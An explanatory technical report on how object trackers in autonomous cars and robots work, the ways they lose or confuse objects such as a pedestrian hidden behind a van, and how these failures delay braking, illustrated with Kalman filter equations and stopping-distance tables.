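# Reliability of AI vision in robots and autonomous cars: how failures to track objects over time affect safety

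## What tracking is and why cars and robots need it

Object tracking is the part of machine perception that follows individual objects over time. Self-driving cars use it to follow the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around them, and a robot needs something similar to stay with the right cup or tool while it works. Much of the difficulty is in following objects that are briefly hidden, such as a woman who walks behind a parked van and steps out at the far end two seconds later, close to the road.

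A camera on an approaching car records this scene as a series of still pictures. The early pictures show a pedestrian, the middle ones show only a van, and the late ones show a pedestrian again. Software that processed each picture separately could not tell that the two pedestrians were the same person. It also could not calculate her speed, which requires two positions known to belong to the same person. It would detect no pedestrian for the two seconds she was behind the van. A car at 50 km/h travels about 28 metres in that time, and nothing in its data would make it slow down for her.

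### Detections, tracks and hidden objects

Detection means finding an object in a single camera frame or sensor sweep. A track is a running record of one object's identity, position, velocity, class (pedestrian, car, bicycle) and history. *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent et al., 2025), a survey of perception software for cars, describes tracking as giving each detected object a consistent identifier over time. The hard part is data association, which means deciding which new detection belongs to which existing track. The software has to do this for every batch of sensor data, typically about ten times a second.

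Occlusion means that an object is wholly or partly hidden behind something else or in a sensor's blind area. Object permanence, a term from the study of infants, means treating an object as still existing when nothing can see it. *BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to driving software by requiring it to keep some representation of every road user it observed earlier but cannot observe now. This covers the woman who walked behind the van, but not a child who has been standing there unobserved all along. A careful driver slows down for that possibility too, but a tracker cannot represent a particular road user the car has never observed.

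Hidden road users are common. Papais and colleagues studied nuScenes, a public collection of about 1,000 recorded driving scenes of some 20 seconds each, and found that roughly 30% of road users were fully unobservable at any given moment, many of them close to the car. The figure is rough because it includes any road user that returned no lidar or radar signal, whether it was hidden or just far away. The researchers also had to reconstruct many of the missing positions from sensor data recorded before and after.

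It is harder to decide how long a system should keep tracking a hidden object. In 2015 Galceran, Olson and Eustice reported in *Augmented Vehicle Tracking under Occlusions for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving* that the standard tracker on their test car lost objects less than a second after they disappeared. After adding a model of how vehicles follow roads, they could track a hidden vehicle for more than 20 seconds, with an average position error under 6 metres after 20 seconds. They simulated these occlusions by withholding the tracker's updates, and every vehicle in that test kept to its lane, whereas a pedestrian behind a van can stop, turn round or get into the van. Papais and colleagues acknowledge that the objects their system remembers become outdated during long occlusions. A system may therefore keep tracking a road user who has left, or place one in the wrong position, and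 a car that never dropped hidden objects would brake for people who were no longer there.

### What the sensors measure

Of the three main sensors, only cameras can read a sign or tell a red traffic light from a green one, but a single picture gives distance only by inference, and darkness and glare degrade it. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to produce a cloud of points with accurate positions in three dimensions, by day or night. Radar does the same with radio waves. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes radar returns as sparser than lidar's and less complete in shape, though generally more robust in bad weather. The robotaxi company Waymo fits its cars with all three sensors so that lidar and radar can fill in when rain or dirt limits a camera's view (Waymo, 2026).

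Companies still disagree about whether a car needs all three. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) contrasts Waymo's position with Tesla's, which relies on cameras alone, and concludes that Waymo's experience strengthens its argument but doesn't settle the debate. Extra sensors help a good deal with fog and darkness but much less with the van, which blocks both cameras and lidar. Some radars can sense through solid objects, as Galceran and colleagues note, but the geometry they return is sparser and less accurate.

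Radar measures speed directly, in a single reading, using the Doppler effect, the change in a wave's frequency when the thing reflecting it moves nearer or further away. But it registers only motion along the line between the sensor and the object, so it doesn't by itself make tracking unnecessary. If an object moves at speed *v*, at an angle θ to that line, radar measures *v* cos θ, which falls to zero for someone crossing at a right angle. The woman stepping out from behind the van crosses at roughly that angle. Wu and colleagues write that a system has to link readings over time, use geometry or bring in another sensor to recover sideways motion.

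*RadarOSV* (Fang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the error can be. Its system combines two radars and estimates sideways motion from three successive frames, which together span 0.2 seconds. In one case, a car crossed the view at 5.9 metres per second, with only 1.5 of that along the radar's line of sight, and the system estimated its speed at 1.2. Sideways motion is hard to measure over so short a time. An object crossing at 2 metres per second moves 0.4 metres in 0.2 seconds, but at a distance of 30 metres the finer of the two radars cannot separate positions less than about 0.7 metres apart. The system also sometimes mistook pedestrians and cars moving at under 2 metres per second for stationary background. The researchers selected these cases as failures, but across the whole test the system recognised 91% of moving objects as moving. To reduce the sideways error, they suggest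 using a longer run of frames, which means relying more on change over time.

### From perception to movement

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design of self-driving software as a chain of steps. Perception uses sensor data to identify what is nearby and estimate the position and velocity of each road user. Prediction estimates where each road user will go over the next several seconds. The planner then chooses a path and speed for the car, and a control layer converts them into steering, throttle and braking.

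For the woman on the pavement, perception might report a pedestrian 25 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right, walking towards the road at 1.4 metres per second. Prediction would put her at the edge of the lane in a second or two. The planner would reduce speed, and control would apply the brakes. Tracking is part of perception, but prediction depends on it most directly, because a forecast starts from a velocity and a history, which a single detection doesn't provide. Stratil and colleagues point out that errors made early in such a chain pass into the later steps. If the system loses her track when she passes behind the van, prediction has no pedestrian to forecast, and the planner will treat the road as empty even if it is working perfectly.

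IoT World Today's *Researchers Enhance Self-Driving Vehicle Safety With Advanced Tracking Tools* describes a University of Toronto tracker that considers up to five seconds of the past instead of only the previous frame. Tracking improved with each extension of the window up to five seconds. Beyond that, the extra processing delayed the output, so a moving pedestrian would no longer be where the tracker reported.

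### Three ways to build the system

The chain above is a modular system, built from separate parts with defined connections between them, so a company can replace one part without rebuilding the rest. Its tracks are explicit, which makes faults easier to find. For example, an engineer can see in the log when a particular pedestrian's record ended. However, a detector may pass on little more than a box and a label, so the later steps lose whatever else the image contained, such as which way a pedestrian was looking.

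End-to-end driving networks are designed to avoid that loss. Engineers train the whole system together on the driving task, so that every internal step is shaped to serve the final plan. Axios lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among the companies taking this approach. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that many systems called end-to-end still contain recognisable intermediate steps, sometimes including tracking. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, regards "end-to-end" as the name of a training method, not a structure. Waymo's own system is trained end to end but also produces an explicit list of objects, and a separate layer checks each path it proposes, according to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025).

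For tracking, a useful distinction between such networks is where they keep their memory of an object. Some produce explicit tracks. Others do what Stratil and colleagues call implicit tracking, in which continuity over time exists only in the network's internal values and no one is given a persistent identity. This can be an advantage when two people cross paths, because the network doesn't have to settle too early which person is which. But it leaves no record for an engineer to read or a separate safety check to test, and it is hard to tell from outside whether the network still represents the woman behind the van.

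Driving systems sometimes lose track of road users who are hidden from view. Papais and colleagues tested how well SparseDrive, an end-to-end network that carries information about objects from frame to frame, located fully hidden road users. It scored 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a memory component left the score at 0 when the network was trained on the standard labels, which leave out hidden road users. Adding labels for hidden road users without the memory component raised the score to only 0.021. The two together raised it to 0.126, and further changes brought it to 0.249, which is still low. So at least part of the failure came from leaving hidden road users out of the training labels.

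Robots increasingly run on a third design, the vision-language-action model. It takes camera images and an instruction in words, such as "put the bowl in the cabinet", and outputs movements, usually a short sequence at a time. Developers start from a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, and train it further on examples of robots at work. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) reviewed 89 works in and around this field and found that most of the models take in only the current moment. They say this is because long histories take a lot of computation to process, and because a model trained on them can come to depend on cues that happen to accompany the right action without being the reason for it.

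A robot's arm often blocks its own camera, and *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must remember the object it is reaching for when this happens. The system combines a video memory of recent seconds with a written summary of earlier events, and it supports tasks lasting up to fifteen minutes. The summary stays short by omitting details. For example, it may record only that three bowls went into the top right cabinet, without listing them as light green, dark blue and bright yellow. That is usually enough for tidying a kitchen, but not for a later request to fetch the bowl that went in first.

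*MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026) tests robot memory with 90 simulated handling tasks, 80 of which hide a cue that the robot needs later. A leading model without memory, trained on 14 of the tasks, succeeded about 21% of the time. Clumsy handling would also lower that figure, so the failures can't all be attributed to forgetting.

### The kinds of evidence

Evidence on how tracking failures affect safety comes from several sources, and each has gaps that another fills. Analysis and simulation can trace how a single error affects braking while everything else stays fixed, but they can't measure how often that error happens on real roads. Crash investigators can reconstruct, almost moment by moment, what a car's software recorded before a collision. But there are few such investigations, and all of them start from a crash, so they can't be used to estimate how often tracking failures happen or lead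 to crashes.

Recall filings describe defects that manufacturers have admitted in cars already on the road, usually in a few paragraphs with little technical detail. Fleet records cover far more driving but seldom separate one cause from another. Over more than 100 million miles, Waymo reported less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have. That is strong evidence about the cars' overall safety, but it doesn't show how often they lose track of someone without hitting them.

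Tests on recorded driving data let researchers run many trackers on the same scenes and count their mistakes against ground truth, the human-checked record of what was there. Most of these tests are open-loop, meaning that the system's output never affects what happens next. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this to stepping into a video replay, where the other traffic moves but doesn't react to the car. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions do affect what happens next. Guan and colleagues argue that open-loop scores by themselves are weak evidence of safe driving, partly because they often don't show whether a system can recover from its own mistakes.

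Tests of vision-language models measure whether a model can tell objects apart in a video and answer questions about them, but a wrong answer in text may not lead to a wrong movement. Robot experiments test the movement directly by checking whether the arm picks up the right object. However, they mostly take place on tabletops, with modest numbers of trials and no objects moving at driving speeds such as 50 km/h.

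## How a tracker works and the ways it fails

Most trackers in autonomous cars use tracking by detection. A detector searches each new camera frame or lidar sweep from scratch, and separate software links the results to the objects already being tracked. *SimpleTrack* (Pang, Li and Wang, 2021) divides this software into four parts: one cleans up the detections, one predicts where each tracked object should be now, one matches predictions with detections, and one starts and ends tracks. It then identifies which part caused each kind of error.

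### One cycle of tracking

Detectors usually produce too many boxes, often several overlapping ones for one car. Pang and colleagues filtered out overlapping boxes, which removed about half the total on the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of recorded drives. The filter also removed boxes around some real objects, so the share of pedestrians with a correct detection fell from 83% to 79%.

Prediction comes next. Most trackers use a Kalman filter, a method from 1960 that combines a prediction with a noisy measurement and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. In one dimension, the prediction takes two equations:

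*x*ₚ = *x* + *v*Δ*t*

*P*ₚ = *P* + *Q*

Here *x* is the estimated position after the previous cycle, *v* is the estimated velocity, Δ*t* is the time since then, and *x*ₚ is the predicted position. *P* is the variance of the position estimate, a measure of how far off it may be, and *P*ₚ is the variance of the prediction. *Q*, the process noise, allows for the object speeding up, slowing down or turning in the meantime, so the prediction is always less certain than the estimate it came from. When a detection arrives, three more equations correct the prediction:

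*K* = *P*ₚ / (*P*ₚ + *R*)

*x*ₙ = *x*ₚ + *K*(*z* − *x*ₚ)

*P*ₙ = (1 − *K*)*P*ₚ

The measured position is *z*, and the measurement noise *R* is the variance of the detector's errors. The gain *K*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves from the prediction towards the measurement. The results, *x*ₙ and *P*ₙ, become *x* and *P* in the next cycle.

Suppose a tracker last estimated that a pedestrian was 10.0 metres along a pavement, moving at 1.4 metres per second, and new data arrive ten times a second. The predicted position is 10.0 + 1.4 × 0.1 = 10.14 metres. The detector then measures her position as 10.30 metres. If the prediction and the measurement are equally uncertain, the gain is 0.5, and the new estimate is 10.14 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 10.22 metres. This estimate is more certain than either the prediction or the measurement. If each of those has a typical error of 20 centimetres,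 the new estimate has a typical error of about 14 centimetres.

These equations assume the velocity is known, but a working tracker estimates it too. A walker who is 16 centimetres further along than predicted is probably moving faster than 1.4 metres per second, so the filter raises its estimate of her velocity a little. *CANMOT* (Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram, 2026) describes a typical full version for cars, which estimates ten quantities for each object: its position and velocity in three dimensions, its length, width and height, and its heading. The full version uses matrices instead of single variances, but the steps are the same.

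Engineers choose *Q* and *R*, which determine how quickly a track responds. A high *Q* and a low *R* push the gain towards 1, so the filter jumps to each new measurement and averages out little of the noise. Osterburg and colleagues found such settings in Poly-MOT, a leading tracker, whose velocity estimates were off by an average of 1.25 metres per second, compared with less than 0.3 for their own versions. With a low *Q* and a high *R*, the track is smooth but slow to show that someone has stopped.

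### Matching detections to tracks

Before correcting any track, the tracker has to decide which detection belongs to which track, a step called data association. The usual method scores every possible pair of a track and a detection, using a measure such as the distance between the predicted and detected positions, and chooses the set of pairs with the lowest total score. Ten tracks and ten detections can be paired in more than 3.6 million ways, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the lowest total without trying them all. A simpler method repeatedly takes the closest remaining pair.

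Many trackers match objects by how much the predicted and detected boxes overlap, rather than by the distance between them. Overlap takes account of an object's size and the direction it faces. But two boxes that don't touch have an overlap of zero whether they are 10 centimetres or 10 metres apart, so overlap fails when an object moves abruptly. Distance still works in that case, but it can match the object to a false detection that is close by and facing the wrong way. Pang and colleagues reduced both problems with a measure that increases with overlap and decreases with the empty space between boxes.

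Trackers also set a gate, a limit beyond which they don't make a match. In Autoware, an open-source driving system, the limits on distance and size depend on the object's class, according to Autoware Foundation's *autoware multi object tracker*. The right gate also depends on speed. For a dataset of autonomous racing, *A2RL Vmax* (2026) describes widening the gate from 2 metres to 8 because racing cars travel so far between frames. On a crowded pavement, an 8-metre gate would include a dozen people.

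The pairing with the smallest total distance between predictions and detections can still be wrong. Suppose walkers A and B pass each other, A heading up the street and B down it, both at 1.4 metres per second. The tracker predicts A at 4.2 metres and B at 4.0, and both predictions are exactly right. Noise puts A's detection at 4.05 metres and B's at 4.15. The correct pairing has a total distance of 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30 metres. The swapped pairing has a total of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 metres, so the tracker chooses it. Each track now follows the other walker but keeps the velocity it built up from its original one, so the output shows both people walking in the wrong direction.

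How long the swap lasts depends on what the walkers do next. If both keep going the same way, the stored velocities move the predictions apart, to about 4.32 and 3.89 metres. The walkers are then near 4.34 and 3.86, so the correct pairing fits much better and the swap ends after a tenth of a second. But if both turn round just as they pass, each track's stored velocity matches the new direction of the wrong person. The swap then becomes permanent and can't be detected from the position data.

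### Starting, coasting and deleting

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) sets out the standard rules for detections that match no track and tracks that match no detection. An unmatched detection starts a provisional track, which the tracker confirms only after a set number of matches within a set number of frames, so that a single false detection isn't treated as an object. The tracker keeps an unmatched track going by prediction alone, which is called coasting, while increasing its uncertainty and lowering its survival score. If the score falls too low or a time limit passes before a new match, the tracker deletes the track.

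Trackers differ in how much evidence they require before they report an object. On the Waymo data, Pang and colleagues required three detections. The tracker in *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) requires five matches and a track age of at least half a second, and it deletes provisional tracks after 0.2 seconds without a match.

Coasting errors grow quickly. If a track's velocity is wrong by 0.3 metres per second when a person disappears from view, its position is wrong by 0.6 metres two seconds later, even if the person never changes pace. *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) shows drone footage in which vehicles passing under a bridge often reappeared away from the position the Kalman filter had predicted, so trackers that relied on motion and overlap treated them as new vehicles.

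### Seven kinds of failure

A late start happens when an object is in view but the tracker has not yet confirmed it. Malvezzi, Pestarino and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing*, timed one on a real circuit, where their car approached a stopped vehicle at nearly 60 metres per second. The system first detected the vehicle at about 80 metres and confirmed it 150 milliseconds later, at 68.8 metres. Because racing cars usually travel at similar speeds, the system first assumes that each new object is moving as fast as its own car. At confirmation, it still estimated the stopped vehicle's speed at 6.6 metres per second. The estimate came close to zero 350 milliseconds after the first detection, with one second left before a collision.

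The roadside system in *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) instead gives every new object a velocity of zero, so a running child would first appear stationary. Late starts barely affect average scores. Pang and colleagues calculated that waiting for confirmation caused only about 0.5% of vehicle positions to be missed. But the delay comes just when an object first appears. For the woman stepping out from behind the van, waiting for a third detection takes 0.2 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 3 metres in that time.

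Track loss is far more common than swapping. In *Immortal Tracker*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined 2,891 cases in which a widely used tracker gave a vehicle a new identity. In 2,890 of them, the tracker had deleted the track too early and started another when the vehicle reappeared. In the other, it had confused two objects. Pang and colleagues found that early deletion caused 95% of such changes for vehicles and 91% for pedestrians, often because the object was hidden or returned too few lidar points. The new track starts with no history, so the tracker has to estimate the object's velocity again.

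Benchmarks count both early deletion and true confusion as identity switches, because the object's label changes either way. True confusion is rare partly because lidar separates objects by depth and vehicles can't pass through one another. People in a crowd get much closer together, and in a flat camera image they overlap. In their review of roadside tracking, *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, Salah, Li and Wang (2026) argue that identity switches and broken tracks cluster where road users are negotiating who goes first. If so, these errors can be rare on average but much more common at the moments that matter most.

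Splitting gives one object two tracks. A lorry half hidden behind a pole can look like two shorter objects, and two sensors can report positions for a car that differ enough to create two records of it. Malvezzi and colleagues compare the recent positions of each pair of tracks and discard the newer one if they stay too close together. Merging is the opposite error, in which two objects share one track. It can start when two tracks settle on the same person, as happens in *CoMotion* (2025), a system that tracks people's poses. The system deletes one of any two tracks that overlap heavily for more than 20 frames, or two-thirds of a second. *CoMotion* notes that this rule sometimes ends a correct track of a hidden person. The track of someone walking close behind another person can overlap with that person's track as much as a duplicate would.

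A ghost track is one that doesn't correspond to a real object. Radar reflections off a metal barrier can produce one if they recur often enough to pass the confirmation rule. To prevent this, Malvezzi and colleagues discard weak radar returns and any that fall outside the race track. The location check works less well in a city, where people can be almost anywhere. A real track can also become a ghost if it keeps coasting after its object has left.

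A tracker can lose an object's history when the object's detected class changes. A detector may label someone pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian in one frame and a cyclist in the next. If the tracker matches detections only to tracks of the same class, it starts a new track for the cyclist, with no record of past motion. Autoware guards against this by running a pedestrian model and a bicycle model on the same object at once, so the track can continue when the class changes.

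In the last kind of failure, the tracker follows the right object but its stored state is out of date. During one overtaking manoeuvre, the car that Malvezzi and colleagues were tracking braked abruptly. Their estimate of its speed was wrong by up to 5 metres per second and took about 1.75 seconds to recover. Their filter adjusts its estimate of each car's speed towards the speed expected on that part of the circuit, which helps when a driver brakes for a corner as usual but not when one reacts to a rival. Sensor data can also arrive late. A car moving at 80 metres per second travels 8 metres during a delay of 100 milliseconds. To correct for this, the system rewinds every track to the time of the measurement, matches the measurement to a track, and then reapplies the later corrections.

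### How long to keep a hidden object

Any limit on coasting is a trade-off between dropping people who are still there and braking for people who have gone. Published trackers set very different limits, so they treat the woman behind the van differently.

| Tracker | Limit on coasting | Her track after two seconds behind the van |
|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 2 missed frames (0.2 seconds) | Deleted |
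| *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* | 0.5 seconds | Deleted |
| *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* | 1 second, or up to 2 in mapped blind areas | Deleted, unless the map marks the spot as hidden |
| Wang and colleagues | None | Kept, but absent from the output until she reappears |

Wang and colleagues raised the limit from 2 frames to 50, changing nothing else. The rate of identity switches among vehicles fell to a twentieth of its previous level, with no significant rise in confusion between objects. This is good evidence that very short limits are a mistake for cars on the road, but weaker evidence for keeping tracks indefinitely, because the recordings last only 20 seconds and they write that they could not test much longer occlusions or dense crowds.

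Their system also avoids ghosts by outputting a track only in frames where a detection matches it, which limits its use for safety. When the woman reappeared, the system would restore her old identity and the velocity she had before, which is a real gain. But for the two seconds she was behind the van, the planner would receive nothing about her, even though the tracker still had her track in memory.

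The longer a tracker goes without detecting an object, the harder it is to match the object to its old track when it returns. Galceran and colleagues simulated nine vehicles passing through a blind area and added increasing error to their predicted positions. Matching began to get worse once the typical error passed about 3 metres. At 6 metres, roughly the error their road model produced after 20 seconds, 80% of the matches were correct. Their method can follow several possibilities at once, such as one for each lane a hidden car might have taken, but following more possibilities creates more chances for a wrong match.

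A single time limit does not account for why the detector missed an object. Suppose a tracker is 90% sure that a pedestrian exists, and its detector finds 90% of the pedestrians in plain view. One miss in plain view cuts the probability to 47%, and a second cuts it to 8%. If the pedestrian is behind a van, the detector could not have found her anyway, so a miss is no evidence of her absence and the probability stays at 90%. The roadside lidar tracker applies a rough version of this idea. It allows longer coasting where a fixed map marks the view as blocked, and it deletes a track immediately if the track moves outside both the map and the lidar data. A fixed map can include a building but not a newly parked van, so a car would have to work out its blind areas from each lidar sweep.

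A tracker can also use weak detections to avoid deleting the tracks of partly hidden objects. A detector may give a pedestrian a confidence of 0.8 in full view but 0.3 when only her head and shoulders are visible, and a tracker that ignores detections below 0.5 will soon delete her track. Pang and colleagues added a second round of matching in which a weak detection can prevent an existing track from being deleted but can't start a new one or change the track's position. This reduced the identity changes caused by early deletion by 86% for vehicles and 70% for pedestrians. Most of the remaining early deletions happened when objects were hidden for a long time or left the field of view and came back, because there were no weak detections to use.

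### Current designs

Trackers built on the Kalman filter still compete with learned ones, and recent work has improved their noise settings, *Q* and *R*. Most trackers of this kind apply the same settings to everything on the road, but Osterburg and colleagues gave each class of object its own. A pedestrian returns few lidar points and can turn suddenly. A bus can't move sideways, but it is often only partly visible, which leaves the position of its centre uncertain. They also aligned the noise with the direction each object faces, so that a car's position can be more uncertain along its path than across it. On nuScenes, the version with the fewest identity switches made 190, compared with 226 when all classes shared one optimised setting and 235 for Poly-MOT, the tracker they built on. They tuned and tested on the same recordings, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. Their tracker still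 deletes a track after a fixed number of missed detections, so it does little for a pedestrian who is hidden for long.

Ordinary tracking scores don't measure whether a filter's estimated uncertainty matches its actual errors. Osterburg and colleagues also compared the two, using a measure that should average 9 if they agree. The version tuned purely for tracking accuracy averaged 2,092, which means its squared errors were over 200 times what its estimated uncertainty implied. The version with 190 identity switches took *R* from the detector's measured errors and averaged 20.4. Even so, about 25% of its errors fell beyond a limit that only 5% should exceed. A planner that used these uncertainty estimates to set its distance from a cyclist would leave too little room.

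Better noise settings also can't make up for a wrong model of motion. *A2RL Vmax* reports that a standard Kalman tracker performed well on most of a race circuit but produced many broken tracks and identity switches in fast corners, apparently because the filter could not keep up with quick changes in movement.

A second group of designs is meant to recover an object's identity after an occlusion. The drone tracker stores each vehicle's appearance along with its motion. It kept the identities of four vehicles that had passed behind a tree, a van, a traffic-light board and a toll-station roof, but gave a new identity to one that was hidden for 50 frames. Two trackers that didn't use appearance made fewer identity switches overall but scored lower on broader measures of consistency, so using appearance has drawbacks as well as benefits. *Fully Distributed Multi-View 3D Tracking in Real-Time*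 (2026) describes a network of cameras that stores the projected paths of coasting tracks and checks new tracks against them. A returning object that matches gets back its identity and history. The network can also give a camera information about objects that have never been in its view, an advantage a single car doesn't have.

Some learned trackers, called query-based trackers, replace the separate matching step. A query is a list of numbers that represents one object. The network passes it from frame to frame, updates it with new sensor data and reads the object's position from it, so the identity stays with the query. Separate proposal queries search for new objects. *SCATR* (Cheong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a query-based tracker for lidar and compares it with a version of the same network trained only to detect objects, using Pang and colleagues' method to link the detections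 across frames. The query-based version made 163 identity switches and the other made 671, though the other scored slightly higher on overall accuracy. The query-based version also processed only 2.9 sweeps a second on the hardware used.

Query-based trackers also start tracking new objects late. During training, almost every object in a scene already has a query, so the proposal queries are rarely matched to an object and the network learns to suppress them. It then gives low confidence to objects that appear after the first frame, including pedestrians stepping into view. Cheong and colleagues reduced this problem by matching spare track queries to new objects during training and by occasionally withholding the query for an object already being tracked. Missed detections fell by about a third. The average confidence for new objects rose from 0.21 to 0.31, still well below the 0.56 for objects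 already being tracked.

Identity switches also take a different form in these networks. Inoue, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Track-Query Updates at Test Time for Multi-Object Tracking*, studied videos of dancers and athletes, who look alike and often overlap. In the dance videos, queries changed more than twice as much from frame to frame just before a switch as in stable periods, and part of that change was towards other people's queries. When two dancers overlap, one dancer's query seems to pick up image features from the other. Subtracting part of this drift raised the main tracking score by an average of only 0.38 points out of 100. The drift may be only one of several causes, or the correction may remove little of it.

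Learning hasn't solved long occlusions either. *Beyond the Image Plane* (2026) notes that recent query-based trackers train on sequences of only two to ten frames. The woman is behind the van for 20 frames at ten frames a second, so training would never include an occlusion as long as hers. Learned trackers also often delete objects by a hand-set rule. *Motion-Aware Transformer for Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) describes one that permanently removes an object once its confidence has stayed below 0.5 for more than 25 consecutive frames.

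All these designs depend on what the detector finds. *NOVA* (2026) raised a tracking score on nuScenes from 2.2 to 22.4 out of 100 for objects from categories absent from the tracker's training. It did so by improving the matching, so poor detections can still account for most of the remaining error. Pang and colleagues measured the limit that detection sets on tracking by giving every correct detection its true identity, which amounts to perfect tracking. Even then, about 22% of vehicle positions and 17% of pedestrian positions were missing because the detector had never reported them.

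## How a tracking error becomes a wrong manoeuvre

A tracking error affects how the car drives by changing the predictions that the planner uses. It is dangerous when it makes the car predict a clear path although a person is heading into it, or predict a person in its path when nobody is there.

### From track to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). A pedestrian 45 metres ahead is 3 metres from the car's path and walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second. The car will draw level with her in 2.25 seconds, by which time she will have walked 3.15 metres. Her predicted position is in front of the car, so the planner brakes.

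Suppose the tracker deletes her track and starts another. The new track has the right position but no history, and in many trackers its velocity starts at zero. Prediction therefore treats her as static, which leaves her 3 metres clear of the car. Once the velocity estimate reaches half her true speed, prediction still moves her only 1.6 metres, and the planner still finds no conflict. Some systems instead give a new object a default path for its class, such as along the pavement for a pedestrian, which also keeps her predicted path out of the road. The car doesn't brake, even though the detector has found her and the planner is working as designed.

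After Pang and colleagues added their second round of matching, this kind of early deletion still caused 88% of the remaining identity switches for vehicles and 72% for pedestrians.

When a tracker actually confuses two people, the predictor works from a false history instead of none, so the predicted path of someone walking towards the kerb can lead back up the pavement. The jump from one person's position to the other's also distorts the estimated velocity. If they are a metre apart and frames arrive ten times a second, the raw positions imply a speed of 10 metres per second. A filter that accepts only a fifth of that still adds 2 metres per second, which is faster than most people walk. *Towards Robust Human Trajectory Prediction in Raw Videos* (2021) shows the standard tracker confusing two pedestrians who met and then separated. The predicted path for one of them suddenly looked very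 different from the paths predicted just before.

A track can also cause a planning error without changing identity, if its position errors are all in the same direction. An error that grows by 0.2 metres per frame, at ten frames a second, adds 2 metres per second to an object's apparent speed. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety argument for perception software, gives the example of a car waiting to turn left. Repeated errors in an oncoming vehicle's position lead to a wrong estimate of its speed, and the car turns across its path. This can happen even when the position error in each frame is small.

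A ghost track is a track of an object that isn't there. If its predicted path enters the car's lane, the car brakes or swerves unnecessarily. This mainly endangers the vehicle behind or whatever is in the next lane.

*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of deliberate interference with sensors, maps how errors spread through driving software. On this map, tracking can make an intermittent error continuous, because a track bridges the frames in which the error is absent. Prediction can then turn an object at medium range into a conflict just ahead of the car. The error causes hard braking or a collision only if it is close to the car or prediction has brought it close. The map is qualitative and was built by hand from published work and expert judgement, so it gives no probabilities.

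### What each reset costs

How much a lost history matters depends on how much distance the car has to spare. A car travelling at speed *v*, with a delay *t* before the brakes act and a deceleration *a*, needs this distance to stop:

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, needs 6 + 28.6 = 34.6 metres to stop. If it first detects a person in its path at 45 metres, it has about 10 metres to spare.

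Suppose each track reset delays the planner's velocity estimate by another 0.3 seconds, slightly longer than a tracker running at ten frames a second takes to collect three detections. If the car keeps travelling at 20 m/s in the meantime, each reset uses up 6 metres. Braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 28.6 metres to stop. If the distance left for braking, *b*, is shorter than that, the car hits the person at a speed of √(*v*² − 2*ab*), where *v* is its speed before braking and *a* is its deceleration.

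| Track resets | Distance left for braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 m | Stops with 10.4 m to spare |
| 1 | 33 m | Stops with 4.4 m to spare |
| 2 | 27 m | Hits at 4.7 m/s (17 km/h) |
| 3 | 21 m | Hits at 10.3 m/s (37 km/h) |

The first reset has no visible consequence, so an observer counting collisions would consider it harmless. The second causes a collision, and the third more than doubles the impact speed. In 2018, a test car in Tempe, Arizona, went through a similar sequence of resets before it killed a pedestrian.

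The result is sensitive to the assumptions. At 50 km/h, the same car could still stop in time after six resets. If the tracker needed half a second to confirm a new track, as the night-time highway tracker described earlier does, one reset would leave the 72 km/h car less than half a metre to spare, and two would cause an impact at 11.6 metres per second. A planner that slows down for any unidentified object near its path, or keeps braking while a track re-forms, would lose less than 6 metres per reset because the car would already be braking.

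### Why missed detections come in runs

Resets usually begin with missed detections. A tracker can coast through a few of them, so the risk of a reset depends on how often several come in a row. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance of missing her in five given consecutive frames is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. If the overall miss rate is still 10% but each miss has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the chance is 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.04, roughly 4,000 times higher.

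At ten frames a second, a run of five or more misses would begin about once every three hours of watching her if misses were independent, but about once every 12 seconds if they clustered in this way. A safety calculation that multiplies single-frame miss rates together can therefore be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

Real misses cluster because their causes last longer than a frame. *PEM* (2023), which models perception errors for simulated testing, lists the main influences on those errors: the object's position relative to the sensors, its properties, anything blocking it, and how the scene changes over time. Lidar, for example, performs worse on dark or unreflective surfaces. A pedestrian in a dark coat, partly hidden by a parked car, will look much the same a tenth of a second later, when a vehicle approaching at 20 metres per second is only 2 metres closer. The vehicle's detector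 therefore works on nearly the same image and is likely to make the same mistake. The 80% figure is only an illustration, and the true figure will differ between detectors and situations.

Detectors can also flicker for no obvious reason. *Failing to Learn* (2017) reported that neural-network detectors often failed to find an object consistently from one frame to the next, even when little had moved. This flicker is less dangerous than a sustained gap, provided the tracker keeps predicting the object's position through the missed frames.

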